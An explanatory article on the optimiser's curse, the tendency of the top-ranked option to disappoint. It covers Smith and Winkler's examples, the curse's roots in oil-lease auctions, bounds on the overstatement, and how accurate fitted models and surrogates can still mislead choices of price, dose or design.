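# The optimiser's curse in model-based decision making, and how uncertainty penalties respond

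## What is the optimiser's curse?

The optimiser's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than estimated. It arises when someone estimates the value of several actions with some error and takes the one with the highest estimate. Overestimated actions are more likely to rank first, so the estimate for the chosen action tends to be too high. The effect occurs wherever people rank things by imperfect estimates, such as investment projects, job candidates, medical treatments or the predictions of a fitted model. Many papers call it the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions.

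James Smith and Robert Winkler, of Duke University's business school, gave the effect its present name in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The paper begins with a team of analysts who have just finished a complex study for an executive and recommend an innovative investment with a large positive expected net present value (its future income minus its costs, in today's money). The analysis looks fair to her and she is inclined to agree, but she has followed such recommendations before, and the results were somewhat disappointing. Smith and Winkler think she has good reason to be sceptical, even if the analysts are honest and their estimates are right on average, because the trouble comes from picking the best-looking project.

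### The terms

The *true value* of an action is the expected outcome of taking it. Smith and Winkler think of it as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real study might cost $50,000, while the complete one would cost millions. The true value is still an average over possible outcomes, so an oil lease with a true value of $10 million can turn out dry. One bad result is therefore weak evidence of the curse. The curse shows up in the average over many decisions, where good and bad luck cancel out but estimation errors remain.

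The analyst has only an *estimate*, which is the true value plus an error. The estimate is *unbiased* if the errors would average zero when the analyst repeated the study many times on the same action with fresh data. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of those errors, which is roughly the size of a typical error. For a prediction from a fitted model, the corresponding quantity is the *prediction uncertainty*.

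Under the *greedy rule*, the decision maker takes the action with the highest estimate, without adjusting it. *Disappointment* is the chosen action's estimate minus its true value, or how far the executive's result falls short of what the analysts told her to expect. Its average over many repetitions is the *expected disappointment*. *Regret* is the true value of the best available action minus the true value of the chosen one, or how much more she could have had. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses both words for the gap between estimate and outcome, so its "expected regret" is expected disappointment as defined here.

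### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of 0. The analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so every estimate is unbiased. The greedy rule picks the option with the highest estimate, which is the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution and averages 0.85. Since every option is actually worth 0, the decision maker's expected disappointment is 0.85.

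When three options are equally valuable, the highest estimate overstates their true value by 85 per cent of the standard error on average. If each option is worth $10 million and the standard error is $2 million, the highest estimate averages $11.7 million. The overstatement grows as the number of options increases.

Each of the three estimates is unbiased. Over many repetitions, the estimate for one option, A, averages 0. A comes top in a third of the repetitions, where its estimate averages 0.85, and in the other two thirds its estimate averages about −0.42. But the decision maker acts on A's estimate only when A comes top, so the low estimates that would offset the high ones all fall in repetitions where she chose another option.

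Smith and Winkler also give a simple example. Two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say $1 million. If the errors are independent, there are four equally likely combinations, and at least one estimate is too high in three of them. The greedy rule picks the option with the highest estimate, so the winning estimate is $1 million too high 75 per cent of the time and $1 million too low 25 per cent of the time, or $500,000 too high on average.

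An estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero for a given true value. The decision maker, however, knows the estimates and not the true values, and she has already used the estimates to pick one of them. An unbiased estimate's average error on the occasions when it is the highest is usually positive. This does not depend on normal errors or equal true values, and a short proof covers any set of unbiased estimates.

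### An overstated gain and a worse choice

In the three-option example, the decision maker is disappointed, but her regret is 0 because every option was worth 0 and no other choice would have done better. The forecast can still harm her, because she may have budgeted for a gain of 0.85 that did not exist.

If the options differ in true value, she can also choose badly. Smith and Winkler placed the three true values at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, kept the standard error at 1, and simulated the greedy rule. Their first set of disappointment figures was wrong, apart from the 0.85 at Δ = 0. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* that article, replaced them after a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out the problem. The corrected figures also yield the expected regret, because expected disappointment splits into two parts:

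expected disappointment = (average winning estimate − true value of the best option) + expected regret

If the estimates are unbiased, the term in brackets is never negative, so expected regret under the greedy rule cannot exceed expected disappointment. The figures that Smith and Winkler withdrew happen to match this term, so subtracting them from the corrected figures gives the regret.

| Gap between neighbouring true values (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option | Expected regret |
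|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Disappointment falls steadily as the gap between the options grows. Regret starts at zero, because choosing between identical options makes no difference. It peaks at a gap a little below one standard error, where mistakes are both common and large enough to matter, and then shrinks as they become rare. A large average disappointment is therefore poor evidence that anyone is choosing badly, since in this example it is largest when the options are identical.

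The greedy rule isn't really to blame for the regret in the table either, because all three estimates are equally reliable and someone who knows nothing else about the options has no better guide than the highest estimate. The highest estimate can be a worse guide when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box has a label with an estimate of its contents and a number for how noisy that estimate is. One label reads 50, with almost no noise. The other nine are very noisy and read anything from 36 to 60, though each of those boxes holds 45 coins. The greedy rule leads to the box marked 60. The disappointment is 15 coins, because the box holds 45, and the regret is about 5, because the best choice was the box marked 50. Each of the nine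 noisy estimates had a chance of exceeding 50 by luck, and five did.

Not everyone counts the worse choice as part of the curse. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes a problem with the forecast, where a naive estimate of the result will be too optimistic even if the decision is sound. That description fits the problem he had worked on, a series of two-way choices with equally noisy data on both sides, better than it fits the ten boxes. As Gelman notes, Smith and Winkler studied options with different levels of uncertainty. With such options, the curse can change which one a sensible person should pick.

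### Where the idea came from

The earliest discussion that *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) cites is a 1971 article by E. C. Capen, R. V. Clapp and W. M. Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. They had noticed that oil companies' leases in the Gulf of Mexico were earning much less than the companies had planned. They reckoned that, leaving out the years before 1950, when land was cheap, the Gulf had paid "something less than the local credit union".

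Their explanation was that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Even if its estimates are right on average over all the tracts it bids on, they will be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 article in *Operations Research*, put this hypothesis into a formal model and established it under much more general conditions.

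In a two-page note in 1974, Keith Brown applied the argument to a single firm. A firm that considers many capital projects and funds only a few should expect the funded ones to bring in less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across all the projects considered. The firm's own selection produces this shortfall, even without competing bidders.

Ten years later J. R. Harrison and J. G. March extended the point to any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. They called the gap between the outcome and the estimate "postdecision surprise". Thaler illustrates it with academic hiring. The more candidates a department interviews, the better the person it hires will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations. Interviewing fewer people would reduce the disappointment but lead to worse hires.

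Smith and Winkler brought these strands together in 2006. They complained that decision analysts and management scientists did not properly appreciate the effect, and proposed a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates. Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007), unaware of their work, studied the same problem in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*. They imagine a country choosing between two ways of teaching mathematics, where one method works better in some school districts and the other in the rest. A planner has test results from a sample of pupils and wants to pick the better method in each district and to predict the national average score if every district used its better method.

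With two methods, the better method's score equals the average of the two scores plus half the absolute difference between them. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average but overestimates the absolute difference on average, because noise that reverses the sign of a small difference still counts as a positive gain. The planner who adds up the winning estimates therefore predicts too high a national score. The planner will also pick the wrong method in some districts, and Rogard and colleagues measure that loss as regret, the shortfall from the best available choice. Gelman counts only three citations of the article in about twenty years and suspects that the dry title did not help.

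### How an auction differs

Thaler describes an auction of drilling rights that are worth the same amount to every company, which economists call a common value auction. Each company has an unbiased estimate from its own experts, and the company with the most optimistic experts is likely to bid the most and win. Competition between bidders therefore tends to select the highest estimate, without any company needing to compare one tract with another. In the optimiser's curse, a single decision maker estimates the values of many options, rather than many bidders estimating the value of one, but the largest of several noisy estimates is too high for the same reason.

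Max Bazerman and William Samuelson showed how strong the effect can be by auctioning jars of coins and other small objects to business students in Boston. Each jar was worth $8. The students tended to guess low, with a mean estimate of $5.13, which should have made overpaying less likely. The winning bid still averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions, so winners lost about $2 on average.

Thaler describes two versions of the winner's curse. In the harsher one, the winner pays more than the prize is worth. In the milder one, the prize is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, but the winner may still make a profit. The milder version corresponds to the disappointment in the optimiser's curse. The harsher version depends on what the winner pays, and therefore on how everyone bids.

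Unlike the executive with her list of projects, a bidder has to think about strategy. It can protect itself by bidding below its estimate, but the right amount depends on its rivals. When there are more of them, it must bid higher to win, but winning is also stronger evidence that its estimate was too high. Fully rational bidders would allow for this and escape the curse, but real ones seem to find it hard. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau studied 18 firms and consortia that bid for offshore leases between 1954 and 1969, and examined what would have happened if each had multiplied all its bids by a constant while the others bid as before. Twelve of the 18 should have bid less. The median of the best multipliers was 0.68, and Texaco's was 0.15.

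A cut of this kind changes which leases a company wins and what it pays for them. If the executive lowers her estimate for every project by the same percentage, her forecast becomes more realistic, but the same project still ranks first.

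## How large is the overstatement, and what makes it grow?

To correct her forecast, the executive needs to know roughly how far off the winning estimate is likely to be. That depends on the number of options, the size of the errors and whether the options share them. Whatever these are, expected disappointment cannot be negative if the estimates are unbiased.

### The proof

Take any set of actions and compare the chosen one with the truly best one. In every repetition,

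estimate(chosen) − true(chosen) ≥ estimate(best) − true(chosen) ≥ estimate(best) − true(best)

The left-hand side is the disappointment. The first inequality holds because the chosen action has the highest estimate. The second holds because the best action's true value is at least as high as the chosen action's, so subtracting it leaves no more than before. The best action's estimate is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero over many repetitions, and the average disappointment is therefore zero or more.

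Ben-Haim's three-line argument holds for errors with any distribution, whether or not they are independent or equally large. It holds even if the other estimates are biased, as long as the best action's estimate is right on average.

The gap in the first inequality is the amount by which the chosen action outscored the best one, and the gap in the second is the regret. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that both gaps average zero only when the best action is certain to come first. Expected disappointment is positive whenever there is a chance of choosing wrongly, but it can also be positive when no choice could be wrong, as in the three-option example.

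### The number of options

The size is easiest to work out when all n options have the same true value and independent normal errors with the same standard error. The disappointment is then just the largest of the n errors. If Φ(x) is the chance that one standard normal error falls below x, the chance that all n do is Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating that gives the density of the largest error, and its average is

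expected largest error = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard normal density. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) has a few lines of code for the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n draws. For 100 draws the gap is 5.015, and by symmetry the highest draw accounts for half of it, or 2.51.

| Number of options (n) | Expected disappointment, in standard errors | √(2 ln n) |
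|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of options. Going from 10 options to 100 adds about one standard error, and going from 100 to a million adds a little over two. The standard error matters more, because doubling it doubles the overstatement. With a standard error of $2 million, the winner of ten equally good projects looks about $3.1 million better than it is.

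More options can also mean noisier estimates. Suppose a firm has a fixed budget for collecting data and spreads it evenly across its options. With 100 options instead of 10, each estimate uses a tenth as much data, so its standard error is about 3.2 times as large. The expected disappointment is then about five times as large.

With many options, the winner's estimate is also almost certain to be too high. If ten options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too low only when all ten errors are negative, which happens less than once in a thousand repetitions.

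Making many separate choices doesn't reduce the average overstatement. *The optimizer's curse* describes a series of choices between two options. If the two options are equally good every time, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, whether there is one choice or a thousand. More choices only make the total overstatement more predictable.

### A simple upper bound

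The last column of the table is a standard upper bound. *MA884* (2025), lecture notes for a course at Boston University, has a short proof. Let M be the largest of n normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let t be any positive number. Then e^(tM) is one of the n terms e^(t × error), so it cannot exceed their sum. Each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), and taking logarithms gives

average of M ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2

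The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

The bound holds even if the errors are not independent (Nobel, 2023, *Gaussian Extreme Values*). If their standard deviations differ, it holds with σ set to the largest one.

The bound is a poor estimate of the actual figure, though. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, found that it gives 2.80 for 50 options, where the exact value is 2.25, and 6.44 for a billion options, where the exact value is 6.09. They recommend against using it as an approximation "unless n is fantastically large", and suggest using the level that a single error exceeds with probability 0.56/n. That gives 2.28 for 50 options and is correct to two decimals for a billion. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation,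 and probability density function*, offer a formula that works on a pocket calculator, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, for from 2 options to 100 million.

### Options of different value

Expected disappointment is greatest when all the actions have the same true value, because the top-ranked action is then the one with the largest error. When true values differ, the top-ranked action's error can be smaller than the largest error but never larger. The middle column of the table is therefore an upper limit on expected disappointment for independent normal errors of equal size, whatever the true values are.

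The disappointment falls further below the ceiling when the best option stands out more clearly. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three evenly spaced options, it is 0.54 when neighbours are one standard error apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The 2006 article gave 0.22 and 0.05, which understated the disappointment by more than half at a spacing of one and by about three quarters at two. Readers of the original would therefore think that modest differences between options nearly eliminate the problem. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes reproduce the original table despite the correction.

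A lead that reliably identifies the best of three options may not do so among a thousand. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, simulated 1,000 options, each with a standard error of 1, of which 999 were worth 0 and one was worth more. The disappointment fell as the best option's lead grew. In this set-up it is about 3.2 with no lead and still about 1.1 with a lead of four standard errors. Even with that lead, the best option is chosen only about three times in four. In the remaining repetitions, the chosen option is worth 0 but overestimated by around 3.4.

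### Shared errors

Estimates for different options often rest on the same assumptions. Smith and Winkler give the example of several ways to develop one oil field, where every estimate depends on the same guess about how much oil is there. If that guess is too high, all the estimates rise together and the ranking may not change.

Suppose every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. Each error can then be written as

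error = σ × (√ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part)

where all the parts are independent standard normal draws. The shared part is the same for every option, so it has no influence on which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the own parts are subject to selection. For options of equal value, the expected disappointment is therefore the figure for independent errors multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ten options and a correlation of 0.75 it is 1.54 × 0.5, or about 0.77 standard errors. Comparing ten such options is a little less misleading than comparing three with independent errors.

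Correlation reduces the disappointment even more when the options differ in value, because the gaps between them become larger relative to the unshared part of each error, which is the only part that can reorder them. With three options spaced one standard error apart and a correlation of 0.75 again, the unshared part has a standard deviation of 0.5 standard errors, so each gap is two of these standard deviations. The disappointment is then 0.21 of these standard deviations, or about 0.1 standard errors, compared with 0.54 standard errors when the errors are independent.

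Expected disappointment is larger when the options' estimation errors move in opposite directions. With two equally good options, it rises from 0.56 to 0.80 when one estimate is always too high by as much as the other is too low.

Real correlations are rarely all equal. *Bounding the maximum of dependent random variables* (Hartigan, 2014) proves a lower bound for any pattern of correlation between normal errors. When n is large, the largest error is at least about λ√(2 ln n) standard errors, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. A small λ means that some combination of the errors nearly cancels out. For equal positive correlations, λ is 1 − ρ, so at a correlation of 0.75 the bound multiplies √(2 ln n) by 0.25, half the true multiplier of 0.5.

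A shared error still affects the forecast. If the guess about the oil is badly wrong, the predicted profit will be too, whichever plan the company picks. When the estimates are unbiased, the direction of this error is unpredictable, but a fitted model's predictions are often biased.

### One very noisy option

The overstatement grows when one option's estimate is much noisier than the others. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and the one with the highest estimate is chosen. If every estimate has a standard error of 1, each option is chosen a tenth of the time, and the expected overstatement is 1.54. If the tenth option's standard error is 5 instead, that option is chosen about 38 per cent of the time, and when it is, its estimate is too high by about 4.9 on average. The expected overstatement rises to about 2.8, and the tenth option accounts for two thirds of it.

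The noisy option can also win when it is a bad choice. If its true value is −1 instead of 0, it wins less than 2 per cent of the time with a standard error of 1, but about 31 per cent of the time with a standard error of 5. Each time it wins, the decision maker's regret is 1.

A noisy option that is no better than the rest can't win more than about half the time, because its estimate is too low as often as it is too high. But the expected disappointment keeps growing with the option's standard error s, approaching 0.4 × s when s is large. Adding more options of ordinary reliability raises the disappointment only slowly, while making one estimate ten times noisier can raise it almost tenfold. An executive with one speculative project on her list should probably worry more about that project's estimate than about the length of the list.

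### How much the choice depends on the errors

In practice, the number of options may be hard to count. Russo and Zou describe an analyst, Bob, who has measurements of 2,000 genes in 1,000 people, along with each person's weight at three times. He looks at some averages and decides to study the weight change between the second and third measurements. He then drops the half of the genes that are barely active and reports the one most strongly correlated with the weight change. He computes only 1,000 correlations, but with different data he might have reported any of 6,000, one for each gene and each of the three possible weight changes.

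Russo and Zou replace the count with a measure of how much the choice depends on the errors. They use mutual information, written I, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two quantities are the identity of the chosen option and the full set of estimates. Since the true values are fixed, the estimates vary only through their errors. The result is

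size of expected disappointment ≤ σ√(2I)

It holds for any way of choosing, as long as large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The proof starts with d, the average amount by which an option's estimate is too high in the repetitions where that option wins. Moving the average of such an error by d takes at least d²/(2σ²) of information. The average of these amounts over the options, weighted by how often each one wins, is at most I. The weighted average of d² is therefore at most 2σ²I, and the weighted average of d is at most √(2σ²I).

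Under the greedy rule, the estimates determine the choice, so I equals the entropy of the choice, which measures how hard it is to predict the winner before seeing the data. If n equally good options have independent errors with the same distribution, each wins with probability 1/n, so the entropy is ln n and the bound is again σ√(2 ln n). When one option is far ahead, the winner is easy to predict and the bound is small. If someone fixes the choice before seeing any data, I and the expected disappointment are both 0.

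A choice can depend heavily on the data without causing any overstatement. Russo and Zou give the example of a researcher who picks the biological marker whose measurements vary most and reports its average. If the measurements are normally distributed, the sample variance is independent of the error in the sample average, so the reported average is unbiased.

Adding randomness to the choice also lowers the bound. If the decision maker picks at random from the ten highest of 100 equally good options, the bound falls from 3.03 standard errors to 2.15. But when some options really are better, randomness may lead to a worse choice even as it reduces the overstatement. In one set of Russo and Zou's simulations, a randomised rule produced much less overstatement than taking the highest estimates, but it found fewer of the good options when they were only moderately better than the rest.

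The bound can be well above the actual disappointment. For the three evenly spaced options, it falls from 1.48 to about 1.19 as the spacing goes from zero to one standard error, while the actual disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54. Russo and Zou construct an extreme case in which the analyst uses the estimate for one option only as a random draw to decide which of the others to take. The choice then carries a lot of information about the first option's error, which makes the bound large, but none about the chosen option's error, so nothing is overstated. For unequal noise, they replace σ² with the average of the options' error variances, weighted by how often each option wins. In the example with one noisy option in ten, this gives a bound of about 6.4, against a true figure of 2.8. Using the largest standard error for every option would give 10.7.

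### Light and heavy tails

Normal errors have light tails, meaning very large errors are extremely rare. When the number of options, n, is large, the winner's error is usually close to the level that only about one error in n exceeds. How fast that level rises with n depends on the tail of the distribution.

The next table compares four kinds of error, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for independent options of equal value. Uniform errors cannot exceed 1.73. The chance of an exponential error larger than x falls by a constant factor for each unit added to x. For the power-law errors (a shifted Pareto distribution), the chance falls roughly as 1/x³.

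| Number of options | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.73 | 4.86 | 13.4 | 155 |

With ten options, the shape of the error distribution hardly affects the disappointment. With a million, assuming normal errors understates the disappointment about thirtyfold if the errors actually follow this power law. The standard deviation is 1 in every column, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

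With exponential errors, the disappointment grows in line with ln n, where n is the number of options, instead of the square root of ln n. Russo and Zou's bound likewise grows with the information instead of its square root. Under the power law in the table, multiplying the number of options by eight roughly doubles the disappointment.

DasGupta and colleagues also work out a more extreme case, the Cauchy distribution. Its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, so an estimate with Cauchy errors cannot be unbiased and expected disappointment is undefined. The largest of n standard Cauchy errors still has a median, which is about n/(π ln 2). That is about 23 with 50 options and 230 with 500, compared with 2.2 and 3.0 for normal errors.

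## Why can a model that predicts well still mislead the choice?

In the examples so far, nearly every option had its own unbiased estimate, like the analysts' separate studies of the executive's projects. Many organisations instead fit one model to past data and use it to score every action they might take. For example, a shop fits a curve to its past prices and sales, then charges the price with the highest predicted profit.

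A fitted model's errors tend to be systematic. If demand drops sharply above some price and the shop has fitted a straight line, the line will be too high at certain prices, even if the shop refits it to new data. The shop picks the price with the highest prediction, so it tends to choose one where the line is too high. The proof that expected disappointment cannot be negative does not cover biased predictions, though, so a model can even be too pessimistic about the action it ranks first.

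The model also gives predictions for actions that the data hardly contain. Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, point out that when a decision affects the outcome, as a price affects demand, the records cover only the decisions people made. A shop that has always charged between $8 and $10 has no sales data at $15, but its demand curve still predicts sales there. The shop's data have poor *coverage* above $10, where coverage means how well the data include the actions that a decision rule might choose.

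The usual accuracy check misses this problem because it compares predictions with outcomes for past actions. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues describe how this happens in protein design in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022). An engineer measures the fitness of some proteins (how brightly they fluoresce, say), trains a model on the measurements and looks for a new sequence with a higher predicted fitness than any in the data. The true relation between sequence and fitness stays the same, but the new sequences come from a different distribution, which depends on the training data and any errors in it. They call this *feedback covariate shift*. The model's error on the old sequences is a poor guide to its error on the new ones.

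### How wrong an accurate model can be

Let R(a) be the model's prediction for action a minus the action's true value, and let a *policy* be a rule that assigns an action to each case. Suppose an analyst uses one model to choose the policy and a second model, trained on separate data, to evaluate it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that the expected overstatement is then the average of the second model's errors over the chosen actions. Leaving aside noise in the outcomes, this gives two different averages of the same errors:

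overstatement = average of R(a) over the actions the policy chooses

mean squared error = average of R(a)² over the actions in the past data

If action a makes up a fraction p of the past data, it contributes p × R(a)² to the mean squared error. That contribution cannot exceed the total, so

size of R(a) ≤ root-mean-square error / √p

The prediction for an action that makes up 1 per cent of the data can be off by ten times the root-mean-square error, and for one that makes up 0.01 per cent, by a hundred times. If the data don't include the action at all, the measured accuracy puts no limit on the error. Actual errors may be much smaller, but Bastani and colleagues construct two examples in which an accurate model badly overstates the value of the action it ranks highest.

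### A straight line fitted to a peak

In the first example, the action is a number t between 0 and 1, such as a drug dose. The outcome rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of 100 at t = 0.99, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. Past doses were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the analyst has unlimited, noise-free data. She fits a straight line through the origin, so her prediction is β × t.

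Least squares sets β to the average of t × outcome, divided by the average of t². The first average is 100 × (1 + 0.99)/6, or about 33.17, and the second is 1/3, so β is 99.5.

The fitted line rises over the whole dose range, so the greedy rule picks the largest dose, t = 1. The model predicts an outcome of 99.5 at that dose, but the actual outcome is 0. A dose of 0.99 would have produced 100. The disappointment is therefore 99.5 and the regret is 100.

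This is a good model by the usual measures. If the peak has height y and lies a distance ε below 1, the mean squared error is ε(4 − ε)y²/12, which is 33.25 here. The root-mean-square error is about 5.8, and the line explains 96 per cent of the variance in outcomes. Moving the peak closer to 1 makes the model even more accurate, but the false prediction rises towards 100.

Below t = 0.99 the line is slightly too low, by at most 1.5. About 98 per cent of the total squared error comes from the last 1 per cent of the range, where the greedy rule selects its option.

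More data won't help, because the analyst already has an unlimited amount and 99.5 is the best-fitting slope. Refitting the model on half of the data gives the same line, so the model looks stable. Sample splitting, which means choosing with one part of the data and evaluating with another, doesn't reveal the error either, because the second model also predicts 99.5 at t = 1. It would have worked in the earlier example of three options worth nothing, where the errors were random and a fresh estimate of the winner would have averaged 0. Randomly assigned past doses rule out the possibility that sicker patients got larger doses, but they don't correct the shape of the line.

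Bastani and colleagues also consider this model well calibrated, meaning that among cases with similar predictions, the average outcome matches the average prediction. That seems too generous. If the analyst sorts the cases by prediction into ten equal groups, the top group has an average prediction of 94.5 and an average outcome of 90.9, which might not worry her. With a hundred groups, the top one has an average prediction of 99 and an average outcome of 50. A close look at the highest predictions or a plot of the data would reveal the error.

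Bastani and colleagues accept that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but they needed it because their example has only one dimension. A model with dozens of features has many more places where a simple formula can fit badly, and nobody can plot them all.

### One coefficient split between two features

A more flexible model could fit the peak, but flexible models also fit noise. Analysts therefore use *regularisation*, which keeps the model from complicated or extreme fits unless the data clearly support them. In the second example, regularisation produces a false gain even though the model can represent the truth exactly.

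An agency sends each person to location A or location B. Each person has a score x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Their outcome is b × x plus noise at either location, where b is positive. Location doesn't affect the outcome, so every policy for assigning people has the same true value. The agency's model has three features: t, which is 0 for A and 1 for B; the score x; and the product t × x, which lets the effect of the score differ between locations. The correct coefficients are 0, b and 0, respectively.

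In the past, the agency assigned people at random but sent nearly all of them to B. For anyone at B, t × x equals x. We can therefore learn from the data that the coefficients on x and t × x add up to b, but hardly anything about how to divide b between them. Ordinary least squares is unbiased, but its estimates of the two coefficients would vary widely from one sample to the next. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is smallest when the two coefficients are equal, because (b/2)² + (b/2)² is half of b², the sum when one coefficient is b and the other is 0. Ridge regression therefore gives each feature b/2.

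The model now predicts b × x at B, which is right, and half of that at A, which is wrong. Someone with a score of −1 would really get −b at either location, but the model predicts −b/2 at A. It therefore recommends A for everyone with a negative score and B for everyone else. Averaged over the whole population, the predicted outcome is

b/√(2π) − b/(2√(2π)) = b/(2√(2π)) ≈ 0.2b

The first term comes from the people sent to B and the second from those sent to A. If b is $1,000 of income, the model predicts an average gain of about $200 per person from targeting, but the true average gain is 0. The regret is also 0, unless moving half the population to A costs something.

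Pulling uncertain coefficients towards zero sounds cautious. Here it makes the unfamiliar location look better for people who would do badly anywhere.

The model is still accurate on past data, because it is wrong only about people at A. If they make up 1 per cent of the data, the model's root-mean-square error, excluding noise in the outcomes, is 0.05b, a quarter of the false gain.

Refitting the model on new data doesn't expose the problem, because the even split comes from the penalty and the new model divides b in the same way. Even the most thorough kind of sample splitting fails, which uses separate samples to train the first model, choose the policy, train the second model and evaluate the policy. Both models share the same bias, so the second also predicts the false gain.

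Whether more data would help depends on how the analyst sets the penalty. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the prediction error can shrink to zero and refitted models can agree more and more closely while the false gain is still at least about 0.13b, minus a term that shrinks to zero. In their proof, however, the share of people at A also shrinks, and the penalty stays large compared with that share. Let q be the share at A and λ the penalty's weight relative to the average squared error. When both are small, the coefficient on t × x is about b/(2 + q/λ), and the false gain is 0.4 times that coefficient. With 1 per cent of people at A, the false gain is 0.18b when λ is 0.1, 0.13b when it is 0.01, and 0.03b when it is 0.001.

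If an analyst kept collecting data, with a fixed share of people at A, and lowered the penalty as the data grew, the false gain would eventually disappear. Bastani and colleagues agree that with a correctly specified model the curse disappears as the data grow without bound. With limited data and many features, though, some combinations of features will usually have too few cases to justify a low penalty. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and boosted trees, which build on shallow ones, have the same weakness because they also regularise.

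They think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data. With little data, the model is visibly unstable and few people would trust it. With a lot of data, the analyst can check the policy against people who received the actions it recommends. In between, there may be enough data for an accurate and stable model, but too few people who received the recommended actions for a reliable check. Accuracy was also the most common defence in the published studies they surveyed.

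### Searching a larger space

When a model's errors are random and independent, the overstatement grows only slowly with the number of options. It can grow faster when the errors are systematic, because a wider search can also reach options further from the data.

Suppose an action consists of ten settings, each between 0 and 1, and past actions were spread evenly over all the combinations. A linear model always makes its highest prediction at a corner, where every setting is 0 or 1. A tenth of past actions lie within 0.1 of that corner on any one setting, but only one in ten billion lies that close on all ten, so a firm with a million records would almost certainly have none that close.

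Targeting also enlarges the search. If each of 20 types of people can be sent to either of two locations, there are over a million possible policies, compared with two if everyone must go to the same place. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) say in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that complex policies of this kind make the curse much worse, even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

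Engineers face this problem when they design shapes with a *surrogate*, a fast model that stands in for a slow simulation. In *ShapeBench*, Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) tested several search methods on aircraft and car shapes. One surrogate predicts the drag of a wing section with an average error as low as 0.37 per cent in smooth flow and 2 per cent after the wing stalls. When they searched for the section with the most lift per unit of drag, the surrogate's figure for the best design differed from the simulator's by about 9 per cent, and the gap reached 18 per cent for some designs tried during the search. They attribute this partly to dividing one prediction by another, which magnifies errors, and partly to the search reaching the edge of the range where the surrogate is reliable. The gap was smaller when they minimised drag over several flight conditions, at most 2.67 per cent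 for the best designs.

When Fazliani and colleagues searched for low-drag car designs, every search method found a shape with very low predicted drag, but the cars had unrealistic, drooping rears. No simulator was available to check the drag, so it's hard to tell how much of the predicted improvement was false. Some of it could be real, because a low rear can reduce drag. In that case the problem was partly a missing requirement, and they suggest adding a minimum ground clearance.

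A larger search also finds more options that are actually good. In drug discovery, chemists use docking programs, which score how well a molecule should fit a protein, to search huge libraries of molecules that a supplier could make. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) compared three searches for molecules that block a bacterial enzyme. Laboratory tests confirmed 2 per cent of the molecules selected from a library of 99 million, 25 per cent from 1.7 billion and 37 per cent from 13.2 billion. Library size may not explain the whole rise, because the team had also gained experience with this enzyme.

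The very highest scores still need care, because some may be false hits caused by flaws in the scoring. In the experience of Mailhot and colleagues, these start to appear when the cut-off is stricter than about the top one in a million, and a cut-off around the top one in 100,000 works best. In a library of 13.2 billion molecules, the top one in a million is 13,200, far more than the 241 they tested. A chemist who tested only the highest scorers could therefore end up with nothing but false hits.

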